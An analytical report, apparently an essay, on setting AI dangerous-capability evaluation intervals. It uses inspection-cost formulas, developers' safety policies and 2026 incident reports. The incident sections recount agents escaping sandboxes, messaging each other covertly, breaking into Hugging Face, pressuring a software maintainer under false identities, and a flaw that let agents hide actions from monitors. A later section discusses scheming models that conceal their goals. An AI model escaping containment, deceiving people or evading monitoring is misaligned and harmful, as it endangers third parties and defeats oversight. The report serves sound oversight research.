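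The five-week figure is rough: with only 14 batches, the 95% range is 1 to 21 weeks. Most of the movement happened in a few jumps, including one in late May that matched nothing in the firm's release log. Once Zhang and Esposito allowed for that jump and the releases, the remaining data were consistent with no drift. The agent therefore behaved more like Duncan's factory process than like their own model, and a hazard of sudden changes might describe it better than a drift rate. Zhang and Esposito could not tell whether the May jump came from an unrecorded change by the firm, an update by the supplier or a different mix of applicants.

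They did not calculate the best interval, because they knew neither the full cost of a batch nor the cost of being wrong. But their figures can be used to work backwards from an interval to the cost of error that would justify it. The reviewers' pay was $7,806 a month, or about $3,600 per batch. With that pay and the estimated drift, reviewing every two weeks is best if relying on an estimate that is off by 0.2 standard deviations costs the firm about $9,700 a week. Across the 95% range for the drift, that cost runs from about $2,200 to $43,000 a week. A manager may find it easier to judge whether such a cost is plausible than to choose κ directly.

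### Changes in the reviewers

Two of the reviewers scored interviews from the same batches, and one gave index scores that averaged 0.79 standard deviations lower than the other's. This difference was larger than the agent's improvement from March to August, when its adjusted score rose by 0.53. Because the stricter reviewer joined in May, the unadjusted scores showed almost no improvement over the whole period.

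No single correction would have removed the difference between the reviewers, because the one with the lower index scores was much stricter about delays in the agent's speech but reported serious failures less often, in 2.0% of interviews compared with 5.0%. Zhang and Esposito could separate the reviewers' effect on the scores from the agent's only because one person had scored part of every batch. They therefore recommend overlapping reviewers, including when AI models grade other models, since a new version of a grader is in effect a new reviewer.

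A developer that changes its graders between two capability evaluations could mistake the effect of that change for a threshold crossing, or miss a real crossing. If it saved the previous checkpoint, it can have the new graders score both that checkpoint and the current one, then compare the results.

### Findings that change nothing

Zhang and Esposito also prove that an evaluation has no value unless its results can change what the firm does. The proof compares two firms with the same agent and the same repair plan, only one of which evaluates. If the plan is fixed in advance, or the firms cannot make repairs, the agent's reliability changes in the same way at both firms and their losses are the same, so the firm that evaluates is worse off by the cost of the evaluations.

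The value of a finding also depends on how many faults the firm can repair. In one example, an agent has two possible faults. Exactly one is real, with equal chances for each, and it will cost the firm 10 unless repaired. Each repair costs 1. A firm that can make only one repair has an expected gain of 4 if it guesses and a gain of 9 if an evaluation shows which fault is real, so the information is worth 5. A firm that can make two repairs gains 8 without an evaluation by making both, so the information is worth only 1. If the firm can't make any repairs, the information is worth nothing.

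A developer that would carry on whatever an evaluation found gains nothing from the finding, and one that already applies its strictest safeguards to every model gains little. Evaluation is worth most to a developer with costly safeguards that it would use only if it knew they were needed. The case for shorter intervals between evaluations therefore depends on which responses are available, and a developer should decide how it would respond before it runs more tests.

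micro1 received findings every two weeks but released changes to the agent's behavior only three times in five months. This suggests that the firm found problems faster than it could fix them, although the same pattern would appear if it preferred to combine many changes in one release. Serious failures rose after the April release to a peak of 6.3% of interviews in early May, then fell to 2.5% by August.

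It is unclear how much the reviews contributed to that fall. Software changes were no more common than expected by chance in the week after reviewers completed their scores, and no entry in the change log mentions a review finding. Support requests about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to technical requests, which is evidence that the agent improved but does not show why. Every interview came from an agent under review, so Zhang and Esposito had no comparison group. They recommend that firms record which finding led to each change and deliberately vary how much they evaluate, so that later data can show whether reviews improve the agent.

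## Published policies: the evaluation intervals AI developers have set

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft have published frameworks for when they will test their models for dangerous abilities. The frameworks define the intervals in calendar time, computation or both, and none derives them from a hazard or a delay cost. Working backwards through the inspection formulas shows what a developer would have to believe about the hazard and the delay cost for these intervals to be optimal.

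### Anthropic's change from three months to six

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, called for an evaluation after every fourfold rise in effective compute and at least every three months. In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold threshold but replaced the three-month limit with six months' worth of post-training improvements. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the shorter interval had forced teams to favor frequent evaluations over more comprehensive ones and better methods.

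In a review of the first year under its policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month limit. The extra days helped teams bring out more of the model's abilities. Even so, some tests lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

The three extra days hardly mattered. If 90 days had been the best interval, extending it to 93 would have raised the total cost by about 0.05%. The quality of the tests matters much more. An accurate test every six months detects a crossing an average of 90 days after it happens. A test every three months that misses a third of crossings at random has the same average delay. If rushing causes more misses than that, testing accurately every six months detects crossings sooner with half as many evaluations. The case for less frequent, more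 accurate tests is even stronger when the quarterly test leaves out step-by-step reasoning, because it would probably miss the same ability every time.

But this is a reason to space out only the thorough evaluations, and a developer can run quick ones in between. In the 90-day example, the optimal plan combined a short test every 3.3 days with a full evaluation every 18 days.

The October 2024 version also contained a form of condition-based inspection. If a model reached a certain level of autonomous ability, Anthropic would evaluate further and speed up work on stronger safeguards, rather than tighten safeguards automatically as under its earlier policy.

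### Risk reports instead of evaluation intervals

Version 3.4 of the policy, in effect since July 8, 2026, sets no interval for evaluations during training. Anthropic instead commits to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly deployed models. It also covers any model in internal use that Anthropic judges could pose much greater risks than earlier models, either by acting against its developers' intentions or by automating research.

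A report describes the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic introduced this gap in July to make it easier to be thorough without having to add recent changes at short notice. A model that goes into internal use just after that date might not be covered by a published report for about seven months.

To cover such cases, Anthropic also promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use is markedly riskier than those it has already analyzed. This rule limits the time from discovery to publication, but not the detection delay. If a model gains an ability in March and staff recognize it in June, Anthropic has until July to publish.

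One of Anthropic's thresholds would be hard to detect at any evaluation interval. Anthropic will consider AI research automated if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause. Testing one checkpoint might reveal the first condition, but the second requires comparing the pace with the fastest progress over at least three earlier generations of models. Unless Anthropic predicts the acceleration, it will recognize that the threshold has been crossed only after progress has been faster for some time. Anthropic revised this definition in April and July 2026 and concedes that the threshold has been difficult to put into practice.

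A developer that doubts its evaluation results can also act before a model has clearly crossed a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold in the previous version of its policy, but it found a crossing increasingly difficult to rule out and the assessments more subjective than it wanted. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. It had promised such a report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so the timing depends on when a stronger model arrives rather than on a fixed date.

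### Triggers at other developers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of December 2023 called for evaluations at every doubling of effective compute. The April 2025 version instead ties evaluations to events, including the planned release of a frontier model and an unexpectedly large gain from a minor update. Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework*, in May 2024, aimed for an evaluation at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. In February 2025 the company replaced those figures with a plan to evaluate its strongest models regularly and to set an alert level low enough to show when a model might reach a threshold before the next round of tests.

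Microsoft's framework combines a six-month interval with a trigger at 10^26 operations of training computation. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers can choose when to run lighter evaluations during development, and can define those points by time, computation or stage of training. The Code also calls for developers to send the EU's AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

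| Policy | Trigger based on computation | Trigger based on time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Fourfold rise | 3 months |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Fourfold rise | 6 months of post-training improvements |
| Anthropic, 2026 | None | Risk report every 3–6 months |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Twofold rise | None |
| OpenAI, 2025 | None | None |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Sixfold rise | 3 months of fine-tuning progress |
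| Google DeepMind, 2025 | None | "Regularly" |
| Microsoft | 10^26 operations | 6 months |
| EU Code of Practice | Developer's choice | Updated report every 6 months |

Developers have generally moved from numerical intervals to judgment about when to evaluate. A release is easy to recognize, but an unexpected gain in ability is not, because a developer learns of it mainly by testing. A rule to evaluate after such a gain therefore works only if the developer has another way to detect it, such as a cheap test on a fixed schedule or complaints from users.

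Google DeepMind's alert level also depends on the interval between evaluations, since a longer wait for the next result calls for a lower level. A developer that tests "regularly" therefore has to choose that interval before it can set the level.

### The delay cost that an interval implies

The square-root rule gives the best interval for a known delay cost. Turned around, it gives the delay cost for which an interval would be best:

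c2/c1 = 2/(λT²).

At the hazard rate in the 90-day example, a three-month interval is best if each day that a crossing goes undetected costs about 21% as much as one evaluation. A six-month interval is best if each such day costs about 5% as much. If an evaluation costs $9,500, like one pass through PaperBench, a developer that chooses six months is acting as if each day with an undetected dangerous ability cost it about $500.

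Few developers would accept that figure, but other quantities in the same formula could also explain the intervals. The table shows these alternatives. Its third column assumes that delay costs $200,000 a day, as in the earlier example, and its last column assumes that a day of delay costs as much as 20 evaluations.

| Interval | Implied daily delay cost, if an evaluation costs $9,500 | Implied cost of an evaluation | Implied chance of a crossing in 90 days |
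|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $2,000 | $950,000 | 0.11% |
| 6 months | $500 | $3.8 million | 0.03% |

The third column is the most favorable to the developers. A comprehensive assessment that includes a laboratory trial with people could cost millions of dollars, so a six-month interval may be reasonable for it, but that interval would be far too long for an automated suite. The last column is harder to defend, because a developer that estimated the chance of a crossing at 3 in 10,000 per run would have little reason to write a policy about it.

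The formula also assumes that harm starts when a model crosses the threshold. A developer might believe that a model can do little damage before release. The evaluation before each release would then provide most of the protection, and the interval would only be a backup. That belief is less plausible when staff use new models for months before the public does. Anthropic's rule on internal models suggests that the company no longer holds that belief.

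Finally, a published interval may be a maximum. Developers may test more often under these policies, even every week, and they have a reason to promise less testing than they do, since missing a deadline is embarrassing even when it is harmless. But outsiders can count only on the maximum. A six-month maximum is twice as long as the 90-day run, so a developer could start and finish such a run without the calendar rule requiring a test.

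### Fourfold steps within one run

A compute multiple can require an evaluation during a run, but it spaces evaluations very unevenly. Suppose the 90-day run uses compute at a steady rate and ends at 16 times the effective compute of the last model the developer assessed. The run reaches four times that model's effective compute on day 22.5 and 16 times on day 90. The developer runs no evaluation for the 67 days in between.

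The table compares the early compute multiples under the assumptions of the 90-day example, with a constant hazard and a test at the end of each run.

| Rule | Days of evaluation | Longest gap | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every twofold rise | 11, 22.5, 45, 90 | 45 days | 34.7 |
| Every fourfold rise | 22.5, 90 | 67.5 days | 58.5 |
| Every sixfold rise | 34, 90 | 56 days | 50.0 |
| Every nine days | 9, 18, 27 and so on | 9 days | 18.6 |

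The sixfold rule does better than the fourfold rule here only because its single mid-run evaluation is closer to the middle. If the run ended at 3.9 times the last assessed model, neither rule would require any evaluation before the end.

An evaluation halfway through the 67-day gap would cost one unit and save about 27. It would be worth running unless the chance of a crossing in those 67 days were below about 0.3%, compared with 7.6% at the constant hazard. To justify fourfold spacing, the hazard would have to fall in inverse proportion to the square of the computation so far. The hazard per day would then drop to a quarter when a model's computation doubled, and a crossing between four and 16 times the old level of computation would be a quarter as likely as one between one and four times that level.

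Loss falls quickly at first and slowly later, so this pattern is somewhat plausible for basic language skills. The checkpoint experiments suggest the opposite for the abilities that worry developers. The software repair model that Qin and colleagues tested made its largest recorded gain in the third of five pretraining stages, and reinforcement learning comes after pretraining.

Another defense assumes that harm depends on the ratio of the model's effective compute to the threshold, regardless of how many days the model took to reach that ratio. Spacing evaluations at equal ratios of effective compute would then suit a hazard that is the same for every doubling. This assumption may fit the risk of an accident that grows with the model's strength, but it fits theft badly, because a thief has as many opportunities in a slow week of training as in a fast one.

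### The sixfold buffer

Anthropic's original policy also supported the fourfold step with a buffer. A model that passed the evaluations was supposed to need at least six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. This buffer is the same idea as the P–F interval, measured in effective compute instead of time.

If the sixfold buffer is sound, the 67-day gap does no harm, because a model that passes at four times the last assessed model's computation cannot cross the threshold before 24 times, and the run ends at 16. The first step has less margin. If the last assessed model only just passed, the new one could cross at six times its computation, on day 34, so the evaluation on day 22.5 would leave 11 days to put safeguards in place. Under the usual rule of inspecting at half the P–F interval, each step would be about 2.4 times, the square root of six, because the buffer is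 a ratio.

Anthropic found that it could not establish the buffer. Its evaluations in one area of risk had not been designed to do so, and its methods could not confidently predict how a model would perform with six times the computation. It relied instead on observation and rough predictions, and considered the danger small because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale. The 2024 policy dropped the sixfold buffer but kept the fourfold interval between evaluations. This removed the main justification for such a long interval, and the policy's new requirement for informal estimates of future progress was a weaker substitute.

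A buffer in computation protects even less against capability gains that need little computation. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, a model went from solving almost no puzzles to solving nearly all of them late in a short stage of reinforcement learning. A developer that counted only training operations could see such a jump long before the next fourfold rise in computation. Anthropic's separate six-month limit for post-training improvements addressed this risk, but a post-training stage may last only weeks.

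### Computation as a clock

Raw training computation has become a poor guide to which models need testing. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. Commenters in backslashN's Shortform (2026) note that the figure reportedly includes post-training, and that the largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

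A trigger at 10^26 operations would never require the evaluation of a model trained with less compute. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, drew this conclusion about regulation, saying that better algorithms had produced much of the recent progress and that a limit of 10^26 could miss capable models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a limit of 10^25 for regulation of large developers, although McCandlish expects the lower limit to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

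A 90-day run that ends at 8 × 10^25 operations passes the lower trigger on day 11 but never reaches the higher one. A fixed trigger still doesn't determine when to test again, and better algorithms will eventually make 10^25 too high as well.

Effective compute is meant to solve this problem by counting improvements in algorithms. In an example from Anthropic's policy, computation and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute rises ninefold. If an evaluation were due after every fourfold rise, the interval would be about 15 months measured by raw computation and about 7.6 months measured by effective compute. If progress doubled in speed, effective compute would rise 81-fold in a year and the effective-compute interval would shrink to 3.8 months.

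That automatic tightening is the main advantage over a calendar, but developers cannot measure effective compute directly. They have to estimate how much computation an older method would have needed for the same result, and the estimate depends on which result they choose. For example, an improvement that helps a great deal with software and hardly at all with prose would have a different multiplier for each.

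### Loss as a clock

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that would directly account for better algorithms. The measure is perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text, and its logarithm is the pretraining loss. A schedule based on loss treats two methods alike if they reach the same loss, even if they use different amounts of computation.

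Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining loss figures for models since GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The test text came from OpenAI's own code, and the data cover only 13 models, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

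If the hazard of a crossing is constant per unit of loss, an acceleration on that scale would also raise the hazard per day about sevenfold. The square-root rule would then shorten the best calendar interval by a factor of 2.7, so a developer that was right to evaluate every six months before February should now do so about every ten weeks. Evaluating at equal steps in loss would cut the six months further, to about 25 days, because it shortens the interval in proportion to the hazard and ignores the cost of the extra tests.

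The main objection to using loss is that it does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, lists several OpenAI models' losses beside their scores on an index of general capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
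| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

If OpenAI had evaluated a model whenever its loss was 0.02 lower than GPT-4o's, it would have tested GPT-4.5, which gained 10 points on the index, and skipped o1 and o3, which gained 15.5 and 22. Three Claude Sonnet models show the same problem on a smaller scale. Their losses are nearly equal, but they scored 130, 133 and 140. Loss can therefore help developers schedule evaluations during pretraining, but they need another measure for post-training.

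Kaplan also objects to using loss as a limit because developers can change the figure by training the model or formatting the test differently, and because such a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Kaplan would combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

Loss per token is also hard to compare across developers. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.90. An equally good model that used 30% more tokens for the same text would have a loss of 0.69. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, so the second model would appear to have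 reached that range only because it splits text into smaller pieces. Measuring loss per character would remove this difference, but developers would still have to agree on a common test text. Neither problem arises for a single developer that keeps the same tokenizer and test text.

### Hold points

Every schedule so far lets people use a model while it is being evaluated. A hold point is a step that may not begin until the work passes an inspection. For example, a builder may not pour concrete until an inspector has approved the reinforcing steel. A hold point for AI would keep a checkpoint out of use until the developer had tested it.

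annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a rule of this kind. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies the exact weights of a checkpoint. For a set number of days afterwards, staff could use the checkpoint only for safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems take longer to find in more capable models. The rule would apply once any checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, and an auditor could grant exceptions in an emergency.

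Training could continue during the wait. annawang considered blocking training until the evaluation was done but feared that developers would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing. The 90-day example supports this concern, since a one-day pause for each evaluation lengthened the best interval from 9 days to 93.

A hold changes what the evaluation interval depends on. Suppose that staff always work with the latest tested checkpoint, and that each day by which it lags behind the newest one costs the developer v per day in lost usefulness. With a new checkpoint every T days and a wait of d days, the average lag is T/2 + d and the daily cost is

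c1/T + v(T/2 + d).

This is the formula for late results with v in place of λc2, so the best interval becomes √(2c1/v), which doesn't depend on the hazard. If tests are accurate and harm comes only from use, the developer can choose the interval without knowing how likely a crossing is.

The developer needs to know the hazard rate, λ, to decide whether to hold checkpoints until results are in. A hold is cheaper when v, the cost of a day's lag, is less than λc2. In the earlier example, where the delay cost c2 is $200,000 a day, λc2 is about $234. If a day's lag costs $100, a ten-day hold with a $9,500 test costs about $2,400 a day in total, compared with $4,450 for using checkpoints at once and waiting ten days for results. If a day's lag costs $500, the hold is more expensive, but it would still be cheaper for a developer that put the delay cost at $2 million a day.

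Some harm can occur before approval. Thieves can steal a checkpoint during its hold, and a model with bad aims could cause damage during training or testing. If the tests miss an ability every time, the only protection a hold gives against it is the delay.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed waits mainly to slow AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes speed limits among five principles for legislation, along with testing, auditing and evaluators who work inside the companies. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) describes the proposal as a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new frontier model for its own AI research. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It applies only to research on improving future models' capabilities, so it is much narrower than annawang's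 rule.

The EU's Code of Practice describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most full evaluations, and fourteen days contain only ten. To finish in time, Anthropic would have to prepare the tests beforehand or start them on earlier checkpoints. A 60-day wait would leave time for a full evaluation and a second one if the first result were unclear.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismissed the 14 days as hopelessly inadequate for slowing the race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). Gould and Bostock quantified a similar objection using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, in which a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays were short because research would continue with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly weaker. elifland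 and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judged limits on research computation to be as good as waits or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two.

For inspection, the same result supports holding a new model until it has been tested. If the previous model is nearly as useful as the new one, v is small and the developer gives up little by waiting. The advantage of holding shrinks if each new model speeds up research much more than the last, which is also when an undetected crossing would be most dangerous.

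A waiting period guarantees time for tests but does not by itself require the model to pass them. Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would instead agree not to go beyond a limit, which would take account of loss and other measures, until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also want safeguards in place before each step up in capability. A hold that depends on such conditions could last for months or years, so developers would have a strong reason to dispute whether they had reached the limit, whereas an auditor can check a 14-day wait with a calendar.

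## Incident reports: how long problems went undetected and what followed

An evaluation schedule affects how soon a developer learns of a problem, but not how soon the developer acts on it. Reports on several incidents in 2026 give enough dates to measure both delays. In the best-documented case, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

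### From the first signs to the intrusion

OpenAI's technical report traces the incident to training runs in May. In many of these runs, OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. On May 8 an agent tried to reach the internet and failed. On May 12 another left a message for other agents on an internal server, and more soon did the same. Some had reached the internet by May 26, and around then an internal team noticed both kinds of activity. The leaders who handled a later security alert were unaware of the messages or did not realize how much they mattered.

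On June 26, agents in a test of hacking ability took control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. On-call staff traced the activity to the test and advised that the run could continue. The server failed late on July 4, and after another alert on July 5 staff took it offline and began a partial fix. Testing resumed on July 7, and by July 8 agents were on the internet again.

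The agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, but OpenAI did not link the intrusion to its own agents until July 20, the day after a new alert. OpenAI informed Hugging Face and began containment that day, disclosed its role on July 21, and published the technical report on August 26.

The table separates the detection delay from the response delay, the time between the first sign and the first action that stopped the activity.

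| Episode | Start | First sign | First containment | Detection delay | Response delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages and internet access in training | May 12 | About May 26 | July 5 | 14 days | 40 days |
| Takeover of the internal server | June 26 | June 27 | July 5 | 1 day | 8 days |
| Renewed internet access and intrusion | July 8 | July 19 | July 20 | 11 days | 1 day |

These figures favor OpenAI because they treat the July 5 containment as the end of the first episode, although it lasted only about three days. If the episode ended on July 20 instead, the response delay was 55 days.

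More frequent checks shorten only the detection delay. If OpenAI had checked for this activity every day in May, it would have noticed after half a day on average instead of 14 days. With the same 40-day response, the total would have fallen from 54 days to about 40. Checking every hour would have saved only another half day.

In July the response was much faster, so daily checks would have helped far more. They could have revealed the renewed internet access by July 9, and a one-day response would have ended it by July 10, before the intrusion began. This assumes staff would have reacted as they did on July 19, not as they did on June 27. OpenAI accepts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals should have led to an earlier response.

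The agents did much of the intrusion's damage within 13 hours, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. A daily check would have had only about a 54% chance of falling within those hours.

### Continuous monitoring

OpenAI had AI systems that monitored its models' written reasoning in many training runs, but it had not applied them to the tests in this incident. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may overstate how early the monitoring would catch future incidents, because OpenAI improved it using what it learned from this one.

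A day's warning is useful only if the response takes less than a day. Responses in May and June were so delayed that a day's warning would have made no difference. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computation needed for monitoring at roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models. If running the model during training costs $500,000 a day, monitoring would add about $100,000 a day, the cost of ten passes through PaperBench. This cost depends on the amount of activity rather than the number of checks, so the square-root rule does not apply. The developer has to decide which activity to monitor and how closely. OpenAI saves money by running inexpensive detectors on all activity and sending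 suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators.

Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

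### The September pause

On September 20 an agent in an OpenAI training run reached the internet despite restrictions. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, but the run continued for another two and a half hours because an automatic shutdown failed, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). Instant detection would have shortened the incident by only 9%. The response took five times the half-hour that OpenAI allows for its most severe alerts.

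OpenAI stopped the affected run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). Training resumed on October 1, 11 days after the incident. The wider pause may have lasted only about six days, since OpenAI decided on it shortly after an announcement on September 25, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

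During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes the stronger containment that resulted.

This was OpenAI's second pause in three months. After the Hugging Face incident, it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. According to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026), the security upgrades from that period had proved insufficient. Anthropic also paused some training, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

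The pauses are evidence that a leading developer can stop training and sometimes will, so an evaluation's findings can lead to action, which is what makes it worth running. OpenAI said in August that its new security standards had been very costly and caused delays, but gave no total. At the $1 million per idle day assumed earlier, 11 days would cost $11 million.

That price makes false alarms expensive. If a $9,500 evaluation has a 1% chance of triggering an unnecessary 11-day pause, its expected cost rises to $119,500. If each day of delay in detecting a problem costs $200,000, the best interval in the 90-day example then rises from 9 days to 32. Quickly checking each alert avoids most of this cost, because staff do not have to pause for an alert they can show is false.

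### When the evaluation causes the harm

The Hugging Face intrusion happened during a test meant to measure how dangerous the models were. A similar case occurred that month during cybersecurity tests at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents took unauthorized action against real people and organizations between July 25 and 28. The institute had given them internet access and disabled some safety filters to measure their full abilities.

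AISI found 19 such actions in 10 of the 122 test runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure a volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the actions.

The problem went undetected for up to three days, but the response took about an hour. After a general security alert on the morning of July 28, AISI stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access to the most capable models. Live monitoring of the tests would have removed most of the total delay. AISI is now introducing live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access. On October 1, it described its security changes and said that work remained.

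OpenAI says another evaluation company, Irregular, told it on July 29 that a test setup had mistakenly given models access to the public internet.

The expected harm from such incidents increases c1, which lengthens the best interval. If a $9,500 evaluation also has a 1% chance of causing a $5 million incident, its expected cost is $59,500, and the best interval in the 90-day example rises from 9 days to about 23.

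That calculation assumes that every evaluation carries the same risk. If only a model that has already crossed the threshold can cause an incident, the risk does not change the best interval. With accurate tests, the first evaluation after the crossing detects it, so the developer runs one risky evaluation whatever the schedule, and testing less often does not avoid it. The AISI results suggest that risk varies greatly between models. Unauthorized actions occurred in nine of 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and in one of 79 runs with the other models.

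Making each test safer may be better than testing less often. If better isolation reduced the chance that a test causes a $5 million incident from 1% to 0.1%, it would be worth up to $45,000 per test. But a more restricted test may be less realistic and miss more of the model's abilities.

Choosing tasks involves a similar trade-off. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its hacking test. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed in the agents' messages during the incident were among those 198. Removing them would probably make the test safer, but unsolved tasks are also the most likely to reveal a new ability. A better first step is to check that every task can be solved as intended, which AISI now plans to do. In some of its runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to infer that the task had no legitimate solution.

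### Problems visible only during training

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint is not enough to detect scheming. Apollo uses this term for a model's covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend, while hiding its intentions or abilities from them. A scheming model would escape detection if it misbehaved only when it could avoid being caught and if its developers could not understand its reasoning. Signs visible partway through training might have disappeared by the end, for example because the developer had trained the model not to show them.

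A developer can be sure of catching such a sign only if the time between evaluations is shorter than the time the sign stays visible. If a sign lasts five days, evaluations nine days apart have a 56% chance of catching it, and an evaluation at the end of the run would usually miss it.

Apollo wants outside evaluators to have three kinds of access:

- Intermediate checkpoints, including the models' raw reasoning. The developer could run the evaluator's tests itself, but Apollo prefers direct access so that evaluators can follow up on unexpected results.
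- Training data, such as worked examples, reinforcement learning tasks and records of the model's attempts at them.
- A log of the developer's decisions during training, including the warning signs it saw and what it changed in response.

The log matters because repeated corrections could teach a model to hide a problem. If a developer responds to each alarming piece of reasoning by training on better-looking examples, the model's reasoning may improve while its underlying goal stays the same.

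Apollo Research suggests starting with two neighboring checkpoints that behave very differently, and sharing only the training data used between them. It does not expect its assessments to delay releases, because they could run alongside training. In May, Apollo Research (2026) also asked for white-box access, which lets evaluators examine a model's internals, because models may behave better when they recognize that they are being tested.

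Apollo thinks scheming is probably easier to detect during training, but is very uncertain about this. It acknowledges that nobody has yet seen a scheming model emerge in practice, so the right tests are unclear. Apollo also plans to run these assessments itself, so it has an interest in their adoption.

OpenAI's investigation partly supports the argument. It found that severe forms of unauthorized communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face incident. Tests of intermediate checkpoints might have revealed that trend. But the finished model misbehaved openly in July, so the case does not show that a test of the final checkpoint would have missed the problem.

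### Why these cases give no hazard rate

Estimating a hazard requires the number of events and the amount of training or testing in which they could have occurred. Developers have published neither in full. The known cases also depend on who looked and what they disclosed. Reuters reported that by late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents as a result of reviewing its models' activity. In another case, outside researchers found 18,000 messages that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had posted on a public wiki over six weeks (Ars Technica, *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*, 2026).

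AISI did publish the number of runs, but its rate of 10 in 122 applies to one task under unusually permissive conditions. The runs were also not independent, because some agents found and used accounts and files that an earlier agent had left. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behavior is elsewhere.

The set-up can greatly affect how a model behaves. In a later test, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT.

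These incidents reflect models' behavior as well as their ability, so a model may have crossed the threshold long before it did something dangerous and someone noticed. The delays in the table may be unusually short, because the table omits problems that nobody has found. AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behavior that went unnoticed at the time.
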